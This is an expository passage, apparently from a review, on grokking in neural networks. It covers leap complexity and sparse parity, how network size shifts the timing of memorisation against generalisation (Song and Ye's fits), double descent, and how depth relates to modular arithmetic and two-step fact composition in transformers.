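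It is harder to show that no faster learning is possible. Part of the evidence comes from correlational statistical query algorithms, which get information about the answer only through queries. Each query returns, with a small error, the average of the answer multiplied by a chosen function of the inputs. For inputs of +1 and −1, such algorithms need at least about d^leap queries. Online SGD uses single examples instead of averages, so this limit does not strictly apply to it. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) therefore describes this half of the conjecture as suggested, but not proved, by the known limits.

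In an experiment, Abbe and colleagues dropped the special training procedure and trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together, with d = 100. The target was the sum of four terms, namely x1 and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen inputs. In that order, the terms add one, four, four and five new inputs. The network learned them one after another, in times of order d, d³, d³ and d⁴, and the test error stayed almost flat between terms.

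These plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient almost vanishes although better solutions exist. The error hardly changes while the network is finding the next group of inputs, then drops quickly as the network fits the new term. Moving from one saddle point to the next is called saddle-to-saddle learning.

The leap can understate how hard a rule is to learn, because it counts a product as present however small its coefficient is. Adding 0.0001 × (x1 + x1x2) to x1x2x3 lowers the leap from 3 to 1, but terms this small do little to help a network with 100 inputs. The leap also leaves out the work of combining the relevant inputs after the network has found them. Abbe and colleagues point out that this can be hard when there are many relevant inputs, even if a simple sum has already revealed them all.

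### Sparse parity and hidden progress

The clearest high-leap function is sparse parity, the task Merrill and colleagues used. It is a single product of k inputs, with k much smaller than d. Its leap is k because there is no smaller product for the network to learn first. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, including two-layer networks of various widths, single neurons with specially chosen response curves, and transformers.

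Networks of all these kinds learned small sparse parities. Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The time before this rise grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent that increased with k. A broad class of algorithms is known to need on the order of d^k queries to learn a product of k inputs, so ordinary training came fairly close to the best that such algorithms can do.

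Barak and colleagues showed that SGD finds the relevant inputs gradually rather than by blind search. From the start, the average gradient is slightly larger for the relevant inputs than for the others, and training gradually amplifies that difference. The weights change steadily throughout the plateau, although this does not show in the loss or accuracy. A blind search would produce similar curves, because a network that tried sets of three inputs at random would show no improvement until it happened on the right one. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 possible sets.

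In online parity learning, training and test accuracy both stay at chance during the long plateau, so there is no memorising circuit for the hidden progress to replace. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, the hidden progress does replace stored answers.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related delay in a linear network that could not memorise its noisy training data. The network first settled on the best solution that used one pattern in the data, and only later found a second. The paper suggests that when the data has many patterns, a network that has learned only some of them can look as if it has memorised the data.

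### Few hidden units first

Saddle-to-saddle learning also occurs when a network trains on a fixed dataset. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) analyse this case for several types of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if a network with few hidden units could produce it. A hidden unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a filter in an image network or an attention head in a transformer.

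Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution. If a second unit is added with all its weights at zero, the output doesn't change and, for many common types of unit, the gradient stays at zero. The larger network then stops improving, even though it could do better by using both units. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients and remain identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

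Zhang and colleagues explain that training passes near these points in linear networks because some patterns in the data are stronger than others. From small starting weights, each pattern grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. Let s1 be the strength of the strongest pattern and s2 the strength of the next. If the weights start at size ε, the second pattern has a size of about ε^(1 − s2/s1) when the first reaches full size. For ε = 0.001 and a second pattern half as strong as the first, that is about 0.03, so the network still behaves almost as if it had one unit. If the second pattern is nine tenths as strong, its size is already about 0.5 and the two stages largely merge.

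In networks whose units respond quadratically to their weights, the separation comes instead from differences in starting size. A unit that starts slightly larger than the rest grows much faster. The general results about standstills cover many network designs, but Zhang and colleagues work out the path between standstills in detail only for certain two-layer networks, partly by informal argument.

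These results fit the claim that short training produces simple solutions, but the simple solutions are crude approximations rather than memorised tables. A network that behaves as if it had one or two hidden units usually can't fit all its training data, so if training stops at an early plateau, the network makes errors on training and test data alike. Memorising thousands of unrelated answers would generally take many units, so by this measure it is a complex solution and should come late in training.

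The order depends on small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the same designs can learn smoothly rather than in stages when they start from different weights. With the large starting weights used in *Omnigrok*, networks memorised first.

### Seeing the same examples again

Most grokking experiments reuse a fixed set of examples, so it matters whether the leap still predicts learning time when examples repeat. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reuse would reduce the number of examples needed only to about d^max(leap/2, 1). *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) disproved this conjecture for a broad class of functions.

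They studied Gaussian inputs and gradient descent that uses the same batch of examples at every step, with a batch size proportional to d. Two steps are enough for the first layer's weights to line up partly with the relevant direction, whatever the function's leap. In one simulation, the target was x³ − 3x, where x is the input's component along a single hidden direction. For Gaussian inputs the leap also counts powers, so this function has leap 3. With d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, repeating the batch produced clear alignment in two steps, while gradient descent on fresh examples had learned nothing. Under the conjecture for online SGD, a leap of 3 would require on the order of 25 million fresh examples.

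The first step adds each example's inputs, multiplied by its answer y, to the weights. When the network processes the same example again, its output depends partly on y, so the second gradient depends on powers such as y² and y³. For y = x³ − 3x, the average of y × x is zero, so the first step gets no signal about the direction of x, but the average of y³ × x is 324, so the second step does.

This shortcut does not help with symmetric functions. The function x⁴ − 6x² + 3 has the same value for x and −x, so no power of the answer correlates with x, and neither method found the direction in the simulations. The product x1x2x3 stays the same when x1 and x2 both change sign, so no transformation of the answer correlates with x1 alone. The same holds for sparse parity with inputs of +1 and −1, which is the standard high-leap task.

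The leap thus measures difficulty for methods that use correlations with the untransformed answer. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes a method that does not use gradient-based training. It transforms the answers first and, for many polynomials, needs only about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a version of the leap that allows such transformations and proves that it is never larger than the original.

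Dandi and colleagues kept the second layer fixed and measured only whether the first layer found the right direction. Their result therefore doesn't show how well such a network would answer new questions, or whether it would memorise its examples first.

### When a slow rule competes with stored answers

The leap theorem does not apply directly to memorising, because online SGD never repeats an example. To conclude from it that a network trained on a fixed dataset will store the answers if the rule has a high leap would require three further premises.

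1. Repeating the examples gives the network no shortcut to the rule.
2. The network is able to store the training answers and does so before it finds the rule.
3. Once it has stored them, training ends or nothing continues to move the network towards the rule.

The work by Dandi and colleagues shows that the first premise fails for many functions, though their shortcut is not available for sparse parity.

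The second requires comparing the time to find the rule with the time to memorise the data, and the leap predicts only the time to find the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures the time to memorise separately, using random labels. A network can also learn the rule before it memorises. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) analyses large networks trained on a fixed dataset whose answers depend on a few hidden directions. At first, the network learns those directions, and its training and test errors stay equal. Much later, it overfits the data and loses most of what it had learned about the directions. In that setting, longer training shifts the network from the rule to memorising. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) argues that studying overfitting requires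 finite, repeated samples, because repetition significantly changes the course of learning.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what still changes the weights after the network has fitted its data. With weight decay and enough examples, the rule can still replace the stored answers. Below Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, even unlimited training would not favour the rule, but because the dataset would be too small, not because of the rule's leap.

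Experiments on sparse parity with fixed datasets test the conclusion more directly. In Merrill and colleagues' task, three of the 40 inputs mattered. There are only 9,880 possible sets of three inputs, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 14 of the 1,000 training examples are nearly enough to identify the right set. The network therefore had far more data than it needed to determine the rule, and the difficulty was finding it by gradient descent. Under the leap conjecture, that takes on the order of 40², or 1,600, fresh examples. Constant factors could change this figure a good deal, but it is close enough to 1,000 that the network may well have had to reuse examples before it found the rule.

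*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) attributes a network's early success on the training data to accidental patterns in the sample, which are much like the noise in Gning and Dohmatob's model. In all five of Merrill and colleagues' runs, a small parity circuit later took over, so the network eventually learned the leap-3 rule.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports similar delays for parities of two inputs out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. With ordinary SGD and weight decay, test error stayed high for a long time before it fell. Barak and colleagues also trained on fixed datasets and found that a network could generalise promptly, late or not at all, depending on the number of examples and the weight decay. The leap was the same in each case, so the leap alone doesn't determine whether a network learns the rule.

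The leap also does not explain the delay in modular addition, and its formula does not give a time for that task. The leap measures how hard it is to pick out a few relevant inputs among many independent ones. A modular addition network receives only two numbers, both relevant, and the difficulty is in combining them. The two tasks may still be hard for a similar reason, because both rules need several parts to work together.

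The parity experiments also can't separate the effect of leap from that of degree, because the two are equal in a single product. A cleaner test would label the same set of examples first with x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and then with x1x2x3. With 100 input variables, the first function should need about 100 fresh examples and the second about 10,000, according to the conjecture. A network trained on a fixed set of 2,000 examples should then learn the first rule within one pass through the data. For the second, it would have to start repeating examples before it found the rule, and could begin to memorise them.

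## Parameter count: which is faster, storing or generalising

A network's size affects how long it takes to find a rule and to store its training answers. If these two times shrink at different rates as the network grows, size can determine which happens first. Song and Ye measured both times over a wide range of sizes in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, and their results are evidence against the idea that small networks tend to memorise.

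Their main task was modular division, in which a/b is the number that gives a, modulo p, when multiplied by b. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on half of all pairs. They varied the parameter count only by changing the width, which is how many numbers represent each symbol inside the network. For p = 113, widths from 20 to 1,000 give between 17,500 and 32 million parameters. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds, for at most 5,000 epochs. One epoch covers 6,328 training pairs in 13 steps. Weight decay removed a thousandth of each weight per step, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiments.

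### How much a network can store

Whether a network has room to memorise its data depends on how many bits it can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity for GPT-style transformers. They measure how much a model has memorised an example by how many bits access to the model saves in describing it. Some of that saving reflects general knowledge, since a model that outputs the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. They therefore subtract the saving that a reference model of the general patterns provides, and call the remainder unintended memorisation.

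Random sequences of symbols have no general patterns, so a network can learn them only by memorising them. Morris and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large random datasets until the number of stored bits stopped rising. That maximum is the network's memorisation capacity. Across networks with one to eight layers and 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, it averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision therefore raised capacity by less than 10%.

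Song and Ye applied the same idea to labels. Their networks output one of 115 symbols (113 numbers and the signs for division and equality), so specifying a label takes log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits if every symbol is equally likely. If a trained network gives the right label a probability of one half, specifying it takes only 1 bit, so the network has stored the other 5.85. The most that the networks stored across a set of random labels rose by about 0.785 bits for each extra parameter.

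This is far below the figure that Morris and colleagues found. Strong weight decay and dropout probably account for part of the gap, since both make storing harder, but neither group tested this. Song and Ye also measured only networks with at most 21,000 parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones. Their figure is best treated as specific to their network design and training method. At their rate, storing the training labels for p = 113, which contain 6,328 × 6.85 or about 43,300 bits, would take about 55,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would take about 12,000.

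### Epochs to memorise and epochs to generalise

Memorisation time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on a random-label dataset the same size as the division training set. Generalisation time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network trained on division needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. Song and Ye also randomised the inputs of the random-label datasets, so the two tasks may differ in difficulty even though their labels contain the same number of bits.

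Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels take up. When Song and Ye plotted the time against f, datasets of different sizes fell roughly on one curve. For ten primes between 97 and 139, they fitted these two formulas, where P is the parameter count:

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

With p = 113 and 150,000 parameters, f is 43,300/(0.785 × 150,000), or about 0.37, and T_mem is 2.94 × e^5.7, or about 880 epochs. The same calculation for other sizes gives the following times.

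| Parameters | Share of capacity (f) | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 170 | 880 |
| 243,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 21 | 7 |

A larger network memorises and generalises faster, but memorisation speeds up more. As the parameter count rises from 150,000 to 243,000, generalisation time falls by about 40 per cent and memorisation time by almost 90 per cent.

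The values for 1 million parameters are unreliable because Song and Ye fitted both formulas only to cases where f was at least 0.22, which for p = 113 means networks with up to about 250,000 parameters. A separate fit of memorisation time over a wider range gives 22 epochs at 1 million parameters instead of 7. Two runs with 1.54 million parameters support the wider fit. They took 17 epochs on average, compared with 18 from the wider fit and 5 from the formula above. The formula for generalisation time also gives values that are too low. One network with 554,000 parameters reached 99 per cent on unseen pairs at epoch 95, although the formula gives 40. It still memorised first, as the formulas imply for networks of that size, reaching 99 per cent on its training pairs at epoch 55.

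Song and Ye suggest why memorising might slow down exponentially. All examples share the same weights, so a change that helps one can disturb the others. Suppose that keeping one stored example intact blocks c of the P independent directions in which the weights can move. If those directions are random, an attempted update keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − c/P of its squared length. After n examples, the fraction is (1 − c/P)^n, or about e^(−nc/P). If progress slows in proportion, memorisation time grows exponentially with the number of examples per parameter.

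For p = 113 and c = 114, the number of alternatives that the right symbol has to beat, this argument gives about 13 for the number in the exponent. The two fits gave 15.5 and 11.1. The agreement is weak evidence, because Song and Ye compared the numbers after seeing the fits and did not measure the blocked directions in a real network. They have no comparable derivation for how generalisation time depends on size.

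### Room to memorise, but no delay

On the division task, the smallest networks underfitted, learning neither the training pairs nor the unseen ones within the limit. Networks of intermediate size generalised immediately, meaning that they reached 98 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs no later than they reached 99 per cent on training pairs, while larger networks grokked.

For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that succeeded had slightly fewer parameters than Song and Ye estimate they would need to store the labels. These networks had no room for the full table and learned the more compact rule.

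Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to store the table and still generalised without delay. The experiments with random labels help to explain why. A network with 113,500 parameters has about twice the capacity needed to store the labels for p = 113, but two runs of that size took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorise them. With 99,000 parameters, neither of two runs had finished after 30,000 epochs. According to the fitted formula, a network with 113,500 parameters generalises on division after about 230 epochs, long before it could have stored the table.

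Song and Ye's scoring makes memorisation look slower relative to generalisation, because they measured training accuracy with dropout on, which lowers it, and accuracy on unseen pairs with dropout off. When they switched dropout off for both, memorisation times on random labels were between two and fourteen times shorter. Even a fourteenfold reduction would leave the network with 113,500 parameters needing more than 700 epochs to memorise, three times as long as it needs to generalise. At 150,000 parameters, however, the same reduction would bring 880 epochs down to 63, well below the 170 needed to generalise. Some networks near that size may therefore have memorised their training pairs shortly before they generalised, even if the measured delay doesn't show it.

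### Predicting where the delay begins

Song and Ye call grokking consistent at a given network size if all ten runs show a delay. They compared the smallest size where this happens with the size at which the measured curves for memorisation and generalisation time cross. Over the ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, so primes whose curves crossed at a larger size almost always needed a larger network for consistent grokking. Consistent grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the crossing.

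Predictions from the fitted formulas were further off, with the typical onset 46 per cent below the predicted size. For p = 113, the formulas cross at 243,000 parameters, so allowing for this error, the onset should be near 130,000. Generalisation was delayed in all ten runs at each of three sizes between 138,000 and 155,000 parameters, although the formulas predict that generalising is much faster than memorising at those sizes. The shortest delays there were two or three epochs, or fewer than 40 steps. In the best-known division run by Power and colleagues, the delay lasted hundreds of thousands of steps.

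The crossing predicted the onset better than the capacity estimate alone, which suggests that learning speed matters as well as storage space. But the comparison has only ten data points, one for each prime. It is also not an independent forecast, because Song and Ye took the generalisation times and the delays from the same accuracy curves. The error also varied between settings. For addition and multiplication, consistent grokking began about 60 per cent below the crossing. When they varied weight decay, they could locate both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the rank correlation fell to 0.81. Their runs with different depths were inconclusive.

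The formulas also imply that consistent grokking should disappear for large primes. The number of labels grows roughly with p², so a larger prime requires a larger network before memorising becomes fast. A network that large also finds the rule quickly. Above about p = 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), the two curves do not cross at any network size.

Song and Ye tested this on primes they had not used for the fit. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. At other primes above 168, some sizes did (three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191). A single run without a delay is enough to rule out consistent grokking, even if the other runs are delayed. At p = 197, for example, eight of ten runs with 3.3 million parameters still had delays of one or two epochs. The directly measured times for that prime also crossed at roughly 12 million parameters,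 although according to the formulas they never should. The prediction is better understood as a rough estimate of where delays become very short.

Song and Ye also varied the amount of training data. With fewer training pairs there is less to store, so memorising should again be faster than generalising. When they trained on 40 per cent of the pairs for p = 197, consistent delays returned at about 760,000 parameters. With 25 per cent, the delays began at about 107,000. These results, from five runs per size, agree with the predicted direction.

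### Memorising first and generalising anyway

A delay in generalising shows the order in which a network learned, but not what it had learned by the end of training. Song and Ye report 17,360 division runs for primes from 97 to 199, each trained on half of the pairs. In 13,407 runs, the network fitted its training pairs first and generalised later. In 3,583 there was no delay. Of the remaining 370, 369 ended without reaching either accuracy target, and one ended with a network that had fitted its training pairs but not yet generalised.

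With this much data and strong weight decay, larger networks were more likely to memorise first, but those that did almost always generalised later. Size affects the final result mainly if training stops during the delay between memorising and generalising, which lasted roughly from epoch 55 to epoch 95 for the network with 554,000 parameters. The smallest networks also ended with poor accuracy on unseen pairs, but they had not memorised the training pairs either.

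### Scarce data and weak weight decay

Other experiments did produce networks that only memorised, and in those cases more parameters helped them generalise. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, each for 400,000 steps. Training accuracy became nearly perfect at moderate widths, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose only at larger widths, a pattern they call model-wise grokking. A comparison of their medium and large networks would therefore support the common claim.

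Weight decay is a likely reason for the difference from Song and Ye's results. Davies and colleagues set it 100,000 times weaker. In Song and Ye's networks, generalisation time scaled with weight decay to the power −0.51 over a hundredfold range. If that relation held over the much wider gap between the two studies, the networks of Davies and colleagues would take more than 300 times as long to generalise, so their medium networks might have generalised with more training steps. Davies and colleagues propose that size and training time play similar roles in general, but demonstrate this for only one task.

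Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied the amount of training data as well as the network's size. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with eleven runs for each combination. A network of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 generalised only partially from 3,000 and needed 4,000 to generalise almost perfectly. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the critical dataset size fell as the networks grew.

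The effect of size was less simple over the full range of widths from 4 to 100.

| Training pairs | Final accuracy on unseen pairs as width increases |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | rises, falls to zero at widths 24 to 40, then rises again |
| 3,000 | rises, dips at widths 28 to 36, then rises again |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | rises throughout |

Huang and colleagues explain the dip by two effects of network size. A larger network can store more answers, and it needs fewer examples before the rule becomes more efficient than storing. With 2,600 pairs, mid-sized networks were large enough to store every answer but too small for the rule to be more efficient. With 4,000 pairs or more, no width met both conditions. The explanation also implies that a harder rule should widen the range of widths that meet both. When Huang and colleagues replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept 3,000 training pairs, the dip deepened,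 and accuracy fell to zero at width 24.

The smallest networks in this study bear on Thomas Dullien's argument that small networks use up their weights on memorising. A network of width 8 could not store 3,000 answers. In some runs it memorised part of the training set, then began to generalise, and its accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the remaining training error. A network that can't store more answers can still reduce the error by learning the rule. The weight norm rose during this change, whereas it fell when larger networks grokked. Other runs with the same settings didn't show the change clearly, so a shortage of parameters can lead a network to learn the rule but doesn't guarantee it.

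Parameter count mattered much more when the network also had to memorise facts that followed no rule. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs that had random labels. To generalise on addition, networks had to be about 1,570 times as large as when they learned addition alone. The random labels plausibly occupied capacity that smaller networks would otherwise have used for the rule. In another experiment, setting aside separate parameters for the two tasks reduced the size needed. The 1,570-fold difference can't be attributed to parameter count alone, however, because the larger networks also had up to eight layers instead of one. Huang and colleagues also plotted only the best of three runs for each setting.

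### Model-wise double descent

The rise, fall and second rise in accuracy with 2,600 pairs is an example of model-wise double descent. Test error follows the same course as in epoch-wise double descent, but with increasing parameter count instead of training time. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces interest in this pattern to 2019 work by Belkin and colleagues, who found it in random forests and simple feature models as well as neural networks.

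Noise is the usual explanation for why test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data. Suppose a linear model has d weights and trains on n noisy examples. If d is well below n, the model can't fit every example, so much of the noise averages out. If d equals n, typically only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, and those weights may have to be very large to fit the noise. If d is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit, and training can find one with small weights that predicts better between the examples.

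A suitable amount of regularisation can weaken or remove the double descent peak, as *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Theorists can calculate the whole curve for linear models and a few related methods, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that no complete theory exists for nonlinear deep networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent as evidence that larger models always generalise better.

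Model-wise double descent differs from grokking because it compares the final errors of separately trained networks, so it does not show the order in which any one of them learned. A linear model can show the peak in error even though it has no rule to discover and no memorising circuit to replace. Conversely, in Song and Ye's runs, delayed generalisation appeared as networks grew, but there was no range of sizes in which networks fitted the training pairs and then failed to generalise.

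Davies and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two effects have a common cause. In their model, a network learns several patterns at different speeds. Some are quick to learn and generalise, others quickly fit the training data but generalise badly, and those that generalise best take longest to learn. In division modulo 97, one quick pattern that generalises is that 0 divided by any other number is 0. Their network learned this early, which briefly raised its accuracy on unseen pairs above chance. Memorising then pushed accuracy on the other unseen pairs below chance, and the network learned the general rule much later. Accuracy thus rose slightly, fell and rose again within a single grokking run.

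*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives some further support for a connection between double descent and grokking. It estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses for different inputs. In both effects, test performance improved as the estimates for training and test inputs diverged. They may therefore share part of their explanation, even though double descent appears across networks of different sizes and grokking appears in a single network as it trains.

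### Larger language models

Morris and colleagues also trained networks of fixed size on increasing amounts of ordinary text. The networks memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, unintended memorisation fell and the networks relied more on general patterns. Test loss peaked roughly when the data began to exceed the network's capacity. Morris and colleagues call the shift to general patterns "grokking", but they varied the amount of data and didn't measure a delay in generalisation. Their result runs against the common claim, because the networks relied more on general patterns when they had too little capacity for their data.

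Large language models usually train on far more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the total. That rate was measured on much smaller networks, and text is easier to compress than random symbols, but neither difference is large enough for the model to store all its training data. It can still memorise particular passages, especially those repeated many times in the data.

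Larger language models also fit their training text faster. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) compared models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. It counted a word as memorised if the model's first choice for that position was correct. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to get 90 per cent of the words right, even when the learning rate was the same. But among models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, smaller models were faster to reach accuracies up to somewhere between 60 and 70 per cent, and larger models were faster to reach higher accuracies.

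The larger models also predicted more of their training text correctly before they began to overfit, which Tirumala and colleagues date to the first rise in validation loss, so overfitting sooner can't be the only reason they fit it faster. These findings agree with Song and Ye's, whose larger networks took less time to memorise. But the measure used by Tirumala and colleagues also counts a word as memorised when the model predicts it correctly because it has learned grammar or general facts. The measure therefore can't show whether increasing a language model's size speeds up storing particular passages more than learning patterns that carry over to new text.

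## Depth: what extra layers allow and what they do not guarantee

A network with few layers can fail to learn a rule for two reasons. Either no setting of its weights computes the rule, or such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. Extra layers can solve the first problem. They can make the second better or worse, depending on how they affect training.

Whether a network can express a rule depends on its width as well as its depth. On a task with finitely many possible inputs, such as modular addition, a single hidden layer can store every answer if it is wide enough. So a shallow network that "cannot express" a rule on such a task is too narrow to store every answer and, at that width, has too few layers to compute the rule step by step.

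### Two layers are enough for modular addition

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives weights that let a two-layer network add two numbers modulo p. The network has one hidden layer, an output layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron squares its total input, which provides the multiplication that the Fourier algorithm requires.

1. Each neuron has a frequency k and two phases, φ1 and φ2, which are fixed shifts in angle. For inputs n and m, it receives cos(A) + cos(B), where A = 2πkn/p + φ1 and B = 2πkm/p + φ2.
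2. The square of this sum contains 2cos(A)cos(B), which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The term cos(A + B) depends on n and m only through n + m.
3. For each candidate answer q, the output layer multiplies the result by cos(2πkq/p + φ3). This produces a wave that depends on n + m − q, along with several unwanted waves.
4. If φ3 = φ1 + φ2, the useful waves from all the neurons peak together at the right answer. The unwanted waves have random phases and mostly cancel.

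The peak grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the unwanted remainder grows roughly with the square root of that number. Wider networks are therefore more accurate, even though the extra neurons only repeat the same frequencies with different phases.

Gromov then trained such networks from random weights on about half of the pairs for p = 97. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, they memorised first and generalised later. The trained weights were periodic, and φ1 + φ2 − φ3 was close to zero for most neurons, as in the explicit solution. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width, because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do. A shallow network can therefore both express the rule for this task and learn it through training.

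The same construction works for any sum of a function of n and a function of m, such as n² + m². Gromov had no explicit weights for multiplication, although trained networks learned it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later gave them, along with weights for sums of many terms. The lack of a known construction is therefore weak evidence that a shallow network can't express a rule.

Two layers were not always enough. On n² + nm + m², Gromov's network got about 97 per cent of unseen pairs right after training on 73 per cent of the table, but on n³ + nm² + m it never got more than 1 per cent right, even after training on 90 per cent. Power and colleagues' two-layer transformer had already failed on the second polynomial. More layers might help, but nobody has shown that a lack of depth caused these failures. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that polynomials divide into those that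 two-layer networks can learn and those that they cannot, and suggests that this division may also hold for transformers and deeper fully connected networks. Gromov concludes that researchers need tasks that require a deeper network in order to measure what depth contributes.

### A rule that takes two lookups

Combining two facts is a task that may require extra layers. To work out the year Barack's wife was born, a network can first look up his wife, Michelle, and then look up her birth year, 1964. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so the network has to do them in order. A network with too few layers to do this can still memorise the answer to each two-step question in its training data.

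Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of this kind with 2,000 entities and 200 possible relations. Each entity had 20 relations to randomly chosen entities, giving 40,000 single facts and about 800,000 two-step facts. Because the connections were random, the network could not guess a two-step answer from general patterns.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on all the single facts but left 5 per cent of them out of the two-step training examples. They built those examples from the other 38,000 facts, with about 7.2 examples for every fact. They could then test the network in two ways, on unseen combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-step examples and on combinations of the 2,000 left-out facts, which it had seen only individually.

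The network was a transformer with eight layers. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never scored above 9.2 per cent on the first test. After about fifty times as many steps, it was almost perfect on that test. It never succeeded on the reserved facts, even after 2 million steps.

To find out how the network answered, Wang and colleagues translated its intermediate states into scores for possible words. They also replaced individual states with states from a slightly different question to see whether the answer changed. Once the network had generalised, its first five layers looked up the first fact to produce the linking entity, Michelle in the example, and carried the second relation forward unchanged. The remaining layers used both to look up the second fact.

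The linking entity was already recognisable in the network's middle layers when the network had only just fitted its training data. Its influence on the final answer grew afterwards. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first mostly stored two-step answers directly and formed the second lookup later. The network had eight layers from the start, but it needed several hundred thousand more training steps to use them for two successive lookups.

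They attribute the change to efficiency. A memorising network has to store about 312,000 items: the 38,000 facts and 7.2 times as many two-step answers. The two-lookup circuit needs at most 76,000, because it stores no more than two copies of the facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. This advantage grows with the number of two-step examples per fact, and the network did generalise sooner when given more of them. At 18 examples per fact, it reached 96.7 per cent on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data.

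Adding entities while keeping that ratio constant enlarged the dataset but did not shorten the delay relative to the time needed to fit the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, rather than its size, as the idea of a critical dataset size implies. The two ideas are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Extra examples in modular addition increase only the resources needed to memorise, whereas extra entities here increase the resources needed by the memorising and generalising circuits in the same proportion, so neither gains an advantage.

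### Why the reserved facts failed

The two copies also explain the failure on the reserved facts. Training pushed the network to store a fact in its upper layers only if that fact served as the second step of some training example, and the reserved facts never did. When the network had to combine two of them, it still found the linking entity, but its upper layers did not contain the second fact.

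A second task shows that the number of facts involved was not the obstacle. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network to say which of two entities had the higher value or whether the values were equal. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The network learned to look up both values at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it also succeeded on reserved facts, again long after it had fitted its training data.

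Wang and colleagues then returned to two-step composition and made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that facts stored in the lower layers were also available in the upper ones. The network then learned to combine reserved facts, though much more slowly than it learned unseen combinations of the other facts. It had as many layers as the original network and fewer separate weights, so the original had enough layers for the general rule. The original had failed because each layer stored its facts separately.

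These experiments did not compare networks of different depths, so they don't show how many layers the task requires. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but failed on the held-out facts in the same way.

### Longer chains and repeated layers

Later studies support this account of how transformers combine facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) examined questions with up to four steps, which the network worked through layer by layer. Changing the entity found in the first step affected the answer most in the first layer, changing the second entity mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later entities mattered in higher layers.

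The study also proves a limit for transformers whose attention pattern does not depend on the query. In the worst case, the product of the number of layers, the width, the number of attention heads and the numerical precision must grow in proportion to the number of steps in the chain. With the other three fixed, longer chains therefore require more layers, although by this formula a wider network could need fewer.

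The limit applies only to the worst case, because some chains have shortcuts. Suppose the entities are hours on a clock and every relation has the form "three hours later" or "five hours later". A network can answer a ten-step question by adding all ten shifts at once instead of following them one by one, and the explicit weights for sums of many terms show that two layers are enough for this. So the number of steps a person would use to describe a rule does not determine how many layers a network needs.

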